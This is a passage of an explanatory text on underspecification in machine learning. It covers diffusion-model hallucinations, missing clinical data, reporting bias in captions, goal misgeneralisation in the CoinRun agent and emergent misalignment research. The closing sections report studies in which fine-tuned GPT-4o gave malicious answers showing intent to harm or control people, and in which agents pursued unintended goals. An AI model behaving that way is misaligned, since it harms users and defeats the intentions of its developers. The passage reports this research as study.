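
The first estimates are blurry because almost any picture could lie behind the noise. As the noise falls, fewer pictures remain plausible and the estimate sharpens. After tens or hundreds of steps, no noise is left.

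### Samples between the clusters

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the training data fall into separate groups. In their simplest experiment, each "picture" was a single number. The numbers came from three tight clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a value like 1.5 would practically never occur. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers and drew 100 million samples from it. Some samples fell between neighbouring clusters, which they call *mode interpolation* (a "mode" here is a cluster).

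These stray samples became rarer as the team increased the training data from 25,000 numbers to 500,000. Using more denoising steps and moving the last cluster from position 3 to position 4 also reduced them. In a version with 25 clusters on a square grid, stray samples appeared only between clusters that were nearest neighbours.

The researchers had chosen the clusters themselves, so they could calculate the ideal estimates exactly. When they used these instead of the network's estimates, no samples fell between the clusters. The stray samples therefore came from the network's approximation. This is gap-filling by the working test from the first section, since a faithful copy of the data would contain nothing near 1.5.

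Two clusters are enough to show how it happens. Suppose that every clean value is either −1 or +1, equally often, and that the network receives a noisy value x. Bell-shaped noise makes +1 more likely than −1 by a factor of e^(2x/s²). Averaging −1 and +1 with the corresponding weights gives

best estimate = (e^(x/s²) − e^(−x/s²)) / (e^(x/s²) + e^(−x/s²)) = tanh(x/s²)

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, with a slope of 1/s² at the midpoint. When s = 1, the slope is 1. When s = 0.1, the slope is 100, and the estimate rises from −0.96 to +0.96 as x goes from −0.02 to +0.02.

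Training does little to make the network learn such a steep curve. At s = 0.1, the midpoint is ten standard deviations from either cluster, so noisy training values almost never land near it. Networks tend to fill this gap in the training data with a smoother curve.

Suppose the network has learned tanh(10x), with a slope of 10 instead of 100. For a sample at x = 0.05, the correct estimate is 0.9999 but the network's is 0.46. If this is the last step, the model outputs 0.46, where no data lie. A sample would rarely still be at 0.05 if the estimates at earlier steps had been correct, but a network whose slope was already too gentle at those steps moves samples out of the middle too slowly. With extra steps, the sample can keep moving. If each step halves the noise and the learned curve stays the same, the sample moves from 0.05 to 0.26, 0.62 and 0.81, toward the cluster at 1. This is probably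 why more steps reduced the strays in the experiment.

### Repeated shapes and malformed hands

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 small pictures divided into three columns. A triangle could appear in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with a 50% chance. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated ones did.

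Averaging the pixels of two training pictures would give two faint shapes, not two sharp squares, so the researchers think the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. On a two-dimensional map of that representation, pictures with squares at both the top and bottom lay between those with only a top square and those with only a bottom one. Such maps can distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the test with exact estimates.

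The last experiment trained a model on 5,000 photographs of real hands against a white background. The model still produced hands with missing or extra fingers. These training pictures showed hands clearly, so such errors can't be caused only by hands being small and often partly hidden in ordinary photographs, for instance behind a cup, which is a common explanation. Nobody can calculate the ideal estimates for photographs of hands, so the case for mode interpolation here rests on the resemblance to the simpler experiments.

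The steep curve suggests a way to detect strays. Near the middle, a small change in the noisy value changes the estimate a lot, so the estimates for a stray sample should keep shifting when others have settled. Aithal and colleagues measured how much the estimate varied over a chosen range of steps and discarded samples that varied too much:

| Data | Impossible samples removed | Possible samples kept |
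|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The filter discards more good pictures than these figures suggest, because most generated pictures of shapes are good. If 5% of 7,500 pictures are impossible, it removes 356 of the 375 impossible ones and 356 of the 7,125 good ones, so half of what it discards is good. For hands, the researchers had labelled 88 good pictures and 40 malformed ones. Their percentages imply that the filter removed about 32 malformed hands and 17 good ones, leaving 8 malformed hands among the 79 pictures it kept. They also had to choose the range of steps separately for each dataset, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

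### New pictures from local patches

Ideal estimates would eliminate the strays, but also everything new. Because a training set is finite, the ideal estimate is a weighted average of the training pictures, and as the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to one of them. The tanh curve is the smallest example, since it leads every sample to −1 or +1. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) concludes that a diffusion model can be original only because it fails to learn the ideal estimates it is trained to produce.

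Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which estimate each pixel from the patch of the picture around it and apply the same rule at every position. They worked out the best estimate possible under these two limits. For each pixel, their formula compares the surrounding noisy patch with every patch of that size in the training pictures. It then averages the central pixels of those patches, giving better matches more weight. Distant parts of the picture can end up matching patches from different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic.

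If the training set consists of two pictures, one all black and one all white, ideal estimates can only reproduce those two. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the local formula can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch, such as broad black and white stripes. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

To test the theory, the researchers gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and measured how well the finished pictures agreed using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. On small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and celebrities, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and dataset. For one network trained on faces, the best match came from a version of the formula that takes patches only from the same position. The researchers had fitted the patch size to the trained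 networks, so the predictions depend partly on those networks. Still, the formula contains no trained weights, and it predicts individual pictures that are unlike any in the training set.

Many image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture and so violates the theory's main assumption. For a network with attention, the median fell to 0.77, compared with only 0.48 for ideal estimates. In many cases, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that the formula predicted.

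The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes, including trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. The patches shrink as the noise falls, to less than about five pixels across in the late stages. Two regions farther apart than that can each turn into a leg, because neither estimate depends on how many legs the rest of the picture has. For the same reason, the network can combine the sleeve of one shirt with the body of another.

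### Disagreement about the cause

Excessive smoothness and local processing are different departures from the ideal estimate, and research since 2024 gives some support to both. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) deliberately smoothed the learned curve by penalising large weights in the network, and got more samples between clusters. Reducing the training data had the same effect. Among models of hands, errors in the estimates correlated with malformed hands (R² = 0.44), though more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

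They also tried the reverse, penalising networks for being too smooth. The share of malformed hands fell from 23.3% to 5.2% in a model that works directly on pixels, but only from 19.7% to 16.5% in one that works on a compressed version of the picture, as Stable Diffusion does. Smoothness is evidently one cause, but its importance seems to vary a great deal between models.

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025), using more denoising steps reduced errors on simple synthetic pictures, as the two-cluster calculation would suggest. But going from 25 to 100 steps often failed to correct the number of fingers on a hand.

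Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, propose a rival explanation that is closer to Kamb and Ganguli's. Each of their training pictures shows four handwritten digits, and the top two add up to the same total as the bottom two. Of the 670 combinations that obey this rule, they left 200 out of the training set. Knowing one digit tells you almost nothing about any other, so a network has to consider all four to find the rule.

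The networks soon drew convincing digits but combined them wrongly. After long training, about 90% of a transformer's pictures followed the rule, compared with 20.6% for a U-Net, the more traditional design. Nearly all the correct pictures repeated combinations from the training set. Fewer than 0.5% of the pictures were both correct and new, whereas four random digits would form one of the 200 combinations missing from the training set 2% of the time.

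Lu and colleagues found that, early in training, both networks' estimates for a digit depended strongly on that digit's own part of the picture. This dependence weakened in the transformer at about the time the network became more accurate and began to memorise. Transformers and U-Nets with attention can use the whole picture, so Lu and colleagues attribute the local processing to training rather than to the network's design. Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to the design, but the two accounts are compatible. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) explains that the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and training selects one of them.

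Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, consider mode interpolation only a partial explanation and the root causes still unknown. They estimate the number of independent ways a finished picture could vary slightly and still be something the model might produce. This number is higher for malformed hands, perhaps because the finger count has become another thing that can vary. On 128 generated hands, the measure separated good from malformed ones better than Aithal and colleagues' filter did.

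Steering the last steps towards lower scores reduced malformed hands from 29.3% to 9.0%. This result is consistent with mode interpolation, because the correction also pushes samples out of the sparse regions between clusters. The correction worked less well on the much larger SDXL, where errors fell from 77% to 53% of 64 pictures. The researchers had searched for a prompt that produced bad hands, so 77% is not a typical rate. They found no single setting that corrected every kind of error.

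### Telling a new combination from an impossible one

The digit experiment shows why a generator can't simply learn to avoid whatever its training pictures lack. If 2 + 9 = 7 + 4 is among the 200 combinations left out, the training set lacks both that picture and 2 + 9 = 7 + 5. Anyone who can add can see that only the first is legitimate, but the remaining 470 combinations fit both the rule of addition and a rule that allows only those 470.

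Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, ask when training pictures determine what an unseen combination should look like. Their example is a peacock eating ice cream, where the training set includes pictures of peacocks and pictures of other animals eating ice cream. If the two halves of the request depended on separate features of the picture, the data would determine the answer, given some assumptions about how features relate to descriptions. But a beak matters both to being a peacock and to eating, and in such cases the data fit more than one answer. Zhang and colleagues show that a method can still construct some suitable pictures if the two halves are compatible with the same beak. To recover the whole range of suitable pictures, they have to assume that cases missing from the training data are rare in the world. Their theory also assumes that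 the combination can occur, so it doesn't cover impossible requests such as a normal hand with six fingers.

Interpolation can also be useful. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not all interpolation is hallucination, and cites earlier work that guided a diffusion model to combine attributes in desired ways that were absent from its training data. For example, if the training pictures showed only smiling and serious faces, a picture of a half-smile would be a good result.

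Measurements inside the model don't reliably identify errors. Sobieski and colleagues point out that a high score on their measure could come from an extra finger or from an elaborate background behind a normal hand. They place memorised pictures and hallucinations at opposite ends of a scale of creativity, with useful novelty in between. To decide which hands were malformed, they relied on human judges, who often disagreed. *RODS* (2025), a study of another correction method, also uses human perception and common sense to label errors. These include hands with the right number of fingers in an anatomically implausible arrangement, which counting alone would miss.

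A program can check generated pictures where people have written down the rules. Bhosale and colleagues trained generators on 190,000 pictures of chessboards and used a chess program to sort the output into illegal positions, copies of training positions, and new legal positions. In the generator that works on compressed pictures, their penalty on smoothness cut the share of illegal positions from 11.7% to 9.3% and increased the share of new legal ones.

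They went further with pictures of playing cards, generating 15,000 after each round of training, adding those that passed an automatic check to the training set, and training again from scratch. The error rate fell from 8.0% to 1.1% over six rounds. By contrast, when Aithal and colleagues trained each new model of shapes on unchecked output from the last one, the share of impossible pictures grew with every generation. The card experiment also kept its original training pictures, which would have helped, but the automatic checker added information about playing cards that the first model had not learned. Bhosale and colleagues had no automatic checker for hands and used three human annotators. They say that reliably detecting these errors in natural images is an open problem.

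## Patterns learned from what was never recorded

Gaps in hospital records are seldom purely accidental. A blood test result exists only because somebody thought the test worth ordering, so a missing result often carries information about the patient. A model can use that information, but the result itself is still unknown, so the model or its developer has to assume something about it, for example that the patient is average or healthy.

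### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing values by what makes a blank more or less likely:

- *Missing completely at random*: the chance of a blank is the same for every patient. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result.
- *Missing at random*: the chance depends only on other information in the record. Suppose a hospital tests everyone over 70 and a random half of its younger patients. Blanks are then more common among the young, but within each age group they are a matter of luck.
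- *Missing not at random*: the chance depends on the unseen value, even among patients whose records otherwise match. Doctors who test only people who look ill create such blanks if the record doesn't mention how the patients looked.

In symbols, values are missing at random if

P(blank | value, rest of record) = P(blank | rest of record)

Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on neither the value itself nor the rest of the record. They are missing not at random if that chance depends on the missing values even after accounting for the rest of the record.

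The first kind is rare in clinical data, according to *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*. Researchers can be sure which kind they have if they create the blanks themselves. *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026) did this in a simulation of patients with sore throats, and one version of the simulation made positive findings more likely to go missing.

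### Ten patients and four ways to lose their results

Many models can't accept a blank, so developers often fill it with the average of the recorded values. Suppose ten patients have these levels of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in some serious illnesses:

0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 2.8, 3.6, 4.2

Their average is 1.8, and three of them are above 2, roughly the level at which doctors start to worry. Suppose also that the four patients with the highest values are over 70. The table shows what happens when a developer fills the blanks with the average of the remaining results.

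| Why results are missing | Missing values | Average filled in | Patients above 2 after filling (really 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician loses two results by chance | 0.8, 2.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| The hospital tests everyone over 70 and half of the younger patients | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 2.1 | 6 |
| Doctors test only the four patients who look ill | The six lowest | 3.0 | 9 |
| The three sickest leave for another hospital before anyone takes blood | 2.8, 3.6, 4.2 | 1.1 | 0 |

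Averaging makes six healthy people look sick in the third row and all three sick people look healthy in the fourth. Even in the first row, where the group's average is exactly right, it misses one sick patient.

The second row is the easiest to repair. The three younger patients with results average 1.0, and filling the other three blanks with that number gives almost the right values. The third and fourth rows can't be repaired this way, because nothing in the record shows how the untested patients differ from the tested ones. The recorded results are correct in all four cases, so the errors come from the assumption about the blanks.

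*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the decision to order a test depends on the quantity it measures, no one can determine from the records how that quantity is distributed among untested patients. In the third row, the record contains four numbers and six blanks. It would look the same if the six untested patients all had a lactate of 5 and the doctors had missed it. More records of the same kind would not resolve this underspecification.

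Some developers fill in a missing test result with an impossible number such as −1 instead of an average. This avoids inventing a result, but Shahin and colleagues point out that the column then shows whether the doctor ordered the test as well as what the test found. A model trained on that column learns from both.

Discarding incomplete records also causes problems. In the third row, it would leave four patients, three of them above 2. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. The sickest group had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest group. Keeping only patients with plenty of data therefore tends to select sick people.

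### Tests whose timing predicts survival

A doctor's decision to order a test can be very informative. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to see how well 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted survival three years later. They first ignored the results and looked only at whether a patient had had each test. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, having had the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and other tests common at routine check-ups.

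Agniel and colleagues then compared test results with timing: the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped. Part of this advantage came from the interval between tests. When they used only one test per patient, the best single predictor was the hour or weekday for 118 tests and the result, or its "high" or "low" flag, for 126. The study did not compare results with the mere fact that somebody had ordered a test.

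White blood cell counts show why the timing of a test matters. Among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly very sick. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival. Some of the rest may be biological, because levels of certain substances in the blood vary over the day.

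A model can validly use this pattern to predict survival at the same hospitals. For 127 of the 210 tests with two consecutive measurements, results and timing together predicted survival better than either alone.

More recently, *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis* directly tested whether missing results can improve a model's predictions. It added *missingness indicators*, extra columns that mark which tests a patient did not have. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The indicators raised the AUC of three models from 0.754 to 0.841, from 0.740 to 0.836 and from 0.797 to 0.822. Some of this gain may come from doctors ordering certain tests once they already suspect cirrhosis. If so, the models' predictions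 partly reflect that suspicion and would help less with patients no doctor has assessed yet.

Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, predicted deaths in intensive care over the next 12 hours, using records from 2001 to 2012. A model given only how often staff had taken each measurement, and how many hours had no reading, reached an AUC of 0.76. A model given the patients' characteristics and the measured values reached 0.85, and adding the measurement pattern raised this only to 0.86. The pattern may have added so little because the second model had already learned some of it. The researchers filled blanks with the median, and a value that recurs exactly in many patients can reveal a blank.

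Other systems, such as the hospital warning system VC-MAES, assume that a blank means a normal result. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* reports that VC-MAES made worse predictions when estimates replaced the assumed normal values. The assumption would work well in the third row of the lactate table, where every untested patient is healthy, and very badly in the fourth.

Learning from missing records can also be unfair. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* notes that people with limited access to health care may have sparse records. Even in intensive care, Shi and colleagues found that staff took Black patients' temperatures an average of 9.65 times in the first 24 hours, compared with 11.70 times for White patients, after adjusting for severity and other characteristics. If a model treats infrequent measurement as a sign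 of health, it will underestimate the risk for the group that staff measure less.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A record can also mislead by leaving out the treatment. In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

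*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in serious danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The explanation came from the project's doctors, who thought the rule was "probably" a true pattern, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

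Invented numbers make the danger clear. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they are treated at home, and that doctors send 95% of them to intensive care. The death rate in the records is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

Asthmatics seem to be at low risk compared with the dataset's patients as a whole, about 11% of whom died. A hospital that sends asthmatics home on that basis will see 20% of them die. The records contain very few asthmatics who stayed at home, and the 46 facts recorded about each patient don't include whether they received intensive care. The model therefore can't separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care.

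By the working test from the first section, this is a problem with the record, because a faithful copy would show the same low risk. The project's logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, also learned the same pattern as the rules, as did the model that Caruana and colleagues trained two decades later. But whether the prediction counts as an error depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal the problem, because the test patients received the usual care too.

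The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on patients. The researchers knew how to correct the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody could see inside the network. Caruana and colleagues' later model gives each patient characteristic its own curve, which a doctor can inspect and redraw. It showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason.

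The curves also revealed an odd way of recording heart rate. The entry was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured the rate or that staff had assumed it was normal. There were no entries between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. The model drew a roughly flat curve across this gap. If a hospital later connected it to a monitor that reports a rate of 80, the prediction would be based on that part of the curve, even though the training data had no examples there. A person would know to treat 80 as normal, like most of the zeros. The problem comes from both the coding, which created the gap, and the model's inductive bias, which filled it.

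### When hospital practice changes

A blank keeps its meaning only as long as people keep ordering tests in the same way. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are going to deteriorate, and that doctors are good at choosing whom to test:

| Practice | Tested patients who deteriorate | Untested patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors test the patients they worry about | 90 of 200 (45%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) |
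| A staff shortage halves testing in every group | 45 of 100 (45%) | 55 of 900 (6.1%) |
| Everyone gets the test on arrival | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | None untested |

A model trained under the first practice learns that an untested patient has a 1.25% risk. After the staff shortage, an untested patient's true risk is almost five times as high. If the hospital starts testing everyone, a model that relies on the presence of a test will estimate every patient's risk at 45%, although only 10% deteriorate. The patients are the same in all three rows and the original record was accurate, so the error comes from assuming that a blank will always mean the same thing.

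*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term *clinical presence shift* for this kind of change, in which hospitals change what they record or when, while the relationship between patients' actual condition and their outcomes stays the same. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, found that missing entries can be valuable for prediction but warns that they can lose this value when recording practices change. In its hypothetical example, nurses write nothing when a routine check finds no problem, so a missing entry is a good sign. If managers then require a tick for every check, that signal disappears. Agniel and colleagues likewise caution that a survival model based on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and that such models need updating as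 practice changes.

Shahin and colleagues show that testing a model at several hospitals is a weaker check than it seems of whether the model has learned biology or local habits. In one of their worked examples, patients whom the model represents identically have outcome rates that differ by 9.6 percentage points between hospitals, although the disease works in the same way at each. The rates differ because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients and the model's summary of each patient loses some detail. Agreement between hospitals doesn't prove that the biology is the same either.

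Measurements that staff take for every patient provide more useful evidence, because nobody's judgement decides who has a result. Shahin and colleagues also recommend studies that deliberately vary which patients get a test. Such studies are easier to justify for an extra blood test than for intensive care, which no hospital could ethically withhold from asthmatics to improve a dataset.

### What people don't bother to write

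Written language has similar gaps, because people seldom mention what everyone already knows. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", citing Gordon and Van Durme (2013) among others. A model that treats frequency in text as frequency in life will rank murder as more common than breathing.

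Colours have the same problem. Kamath and colleagues note that "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana". Suppose that 90% of the bananas people write about are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 20% of the green ones. Green's share of the mentions is then

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 69%

In written text, the colours of bananas are missing not at random, since the chance that a writer records the colour depends on the colour. Estimating the real proportions requires knowing how often writers mention each colour when they describe a banana of that colour, which can't be worked out from the mentions alone. If a language model says that most bananas are green because it has copied the proportions in the text, the error comes from what writers chose to record.

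Pictures can supply colours that the text leaves out. Kamath and colleagues, citing a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, say that models trained on both pictures and text handle such colours well. They suggest this is because colours combine simply. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. The phrases "before a game" and "before an exam" share no such visible feature.

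Kamath and colleagues looked at four things that captions tend to omit: position, number, time and negation. Someone captioning a photo of a dog and a cat has no reason to add that there are no parrots. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, use negation to describe something in the picture. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

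Their negation test gave a model a picture of an object and four captions of the form "a photo of a shirt that is not red". Three captions denied qualities the object had, so only the fourth was true. Random guessing would score 25%. Versions of CLIP, the picture-and-text network described earlier, scored 11.5–15.5%. They tended to ignore the word "not" and choose a caption whose adjective matched the picture, which was always wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 22% and its o1 model 65%, while people got everything right. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

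When a model trained on image captions treats "not red" as "red", both the captions and the model contribute to the mistake. A model that accurately reproduced how the captions use "not" would avoid it, but the word appears so rarely that ignoring it barely increases training loss. Similarly, a model that answers questions about pictures can ignore the pictures when the questions already predict the answers.

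More data of the same kind helped little. Kamath and colleagues compared CLIP models trained on 80 million to 2 billion pictures, and the error rate on negation stayed at about 87%. Changing the instructions given to caption writers had a much larger effect. When paid participants described 100 photographs under the instructions for COCO, a widely used set of captioned pictures, two of their captions contained negation and two described time. When the researchers explicitly asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

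They also tested whether training on such captions would improve a model's counting. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. The gain was modest, but it came from a small amount of extra training.

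A model given a picture may not use it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* that vision-language models still often favour cues in the wording over what the picture shows. Such a model could give the colour that people usually write about even when the picture shows a different one.

Developers can also ask another model to write the missing descriptions. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, with instructions to mention the number of objects and their positions. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the resulting data, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% described a number of things visible in the picture. Many of the other descriptions were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right. LLaVA was therefore trained partly on GPT-4's guesses about what the captions left out.

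## Goals and habits that the training examples did not settle

Gaps in training data can also leave open what a system will aim for. Suppose a reward is in the same place every time. A system that learns to find the reward and one that learns to go to that place will score equally well, and nobody can tell them apart until the reward moves.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program, or *agent*, to play it. The agent received the pixels on the screen as input. It earned 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else.

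In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. There were 100,000 different levels, so the agent had to learn to run and jump in general rather than memorise a few routes. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so this is a case of underspecification. Langosco and colleagues call the outcome *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursues something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour. The reward was correct, so defining it more carefully would not have helped.

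The failure rate can be misleading because a character that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that treats the coin as invisible, so the coin may have influenced their agent slightly.

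The agent followed the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 in 100,000) had it in a random place, and more such levels helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in half of those levels, it loses only about 1% of the total reward, so a small difference in reward can be enough to distinguish two goals. The coins also don't have to appear in every position during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

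But a little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When they varied its position within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

### Which goal an agent picks up

The CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and the two share much of one network. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic valued the end of the level highly whether or not a coin was there, and most highly when the character was touching the wall. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to get to the wall, the character should have stopped there, but it ran straight through in all 114 cases. The actor and the critic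 had filled the gap differently despite learning from the same levels, and neither had learned to treat the coin as the goal.

Another maze tested colour against shape. The agent trained with a yellow diagonal line as its target, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training mazes favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the agent's inductive bias. Going for the gem is a mistake only if the developer wanted the agent to seek lines, which the training data didn't specify.

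Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that use simpler features than the intended one, or that can be achieved more often. They illustrate the second case with a game in which an agent collects keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest it opens. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

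An agent can also fail because it has lost its skills, and the researchers propose a way to tell the two failures apart. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and

P(path | some goal) > P(path | some fixed routine)

where each side is an average over many possible goals or routines. On a small grid, they calculated this for paths they had constructed themselves. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of about 7%. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

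### Equal scores on the usual test

Underspecification is common outside games too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start with an epidemic. Early on, nearly everybody is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Suppose the data show a growth rate of 0.3 per day. This fits β = 0.8 with D = 2, and it fits β = 0.4 with D = 10. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, the first pair implies that about 8% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies about 40%. Early case counts can't distinguish them. In the researchers' simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

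They looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the order of the examples. They then tested all 50 on ordinary pictures and on severely altered ones:

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
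| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict which copies would do well on the pixelated ones. Similarly, the accuracy of ten versions of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

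D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model called BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the usual test, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes, for example by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

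Retraining a model with another random seed reveals only some of what the training data left open, because the copies can share an assumption, as the piecewise-linear networks in the first section did. Langosco and colleagues' agents behaved the same way across several seeds, although the training levels were consistent with more than one goal.

### Narrow training, broad changes

A language model has learned a great deal before fine-tuning, so a small set of examples can change its behavior far beyond the subject they cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this *emergent misalignment*.

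Another experiment from Betley's group used no harmful content. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how training on archaic names for birds led a language model to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The training examples fit both a narrow rule (use old names for birds) and a broad one (answer as someone from the nineteenth century would).

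Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the insecure-code result at OpenAI and extended it. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it with 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

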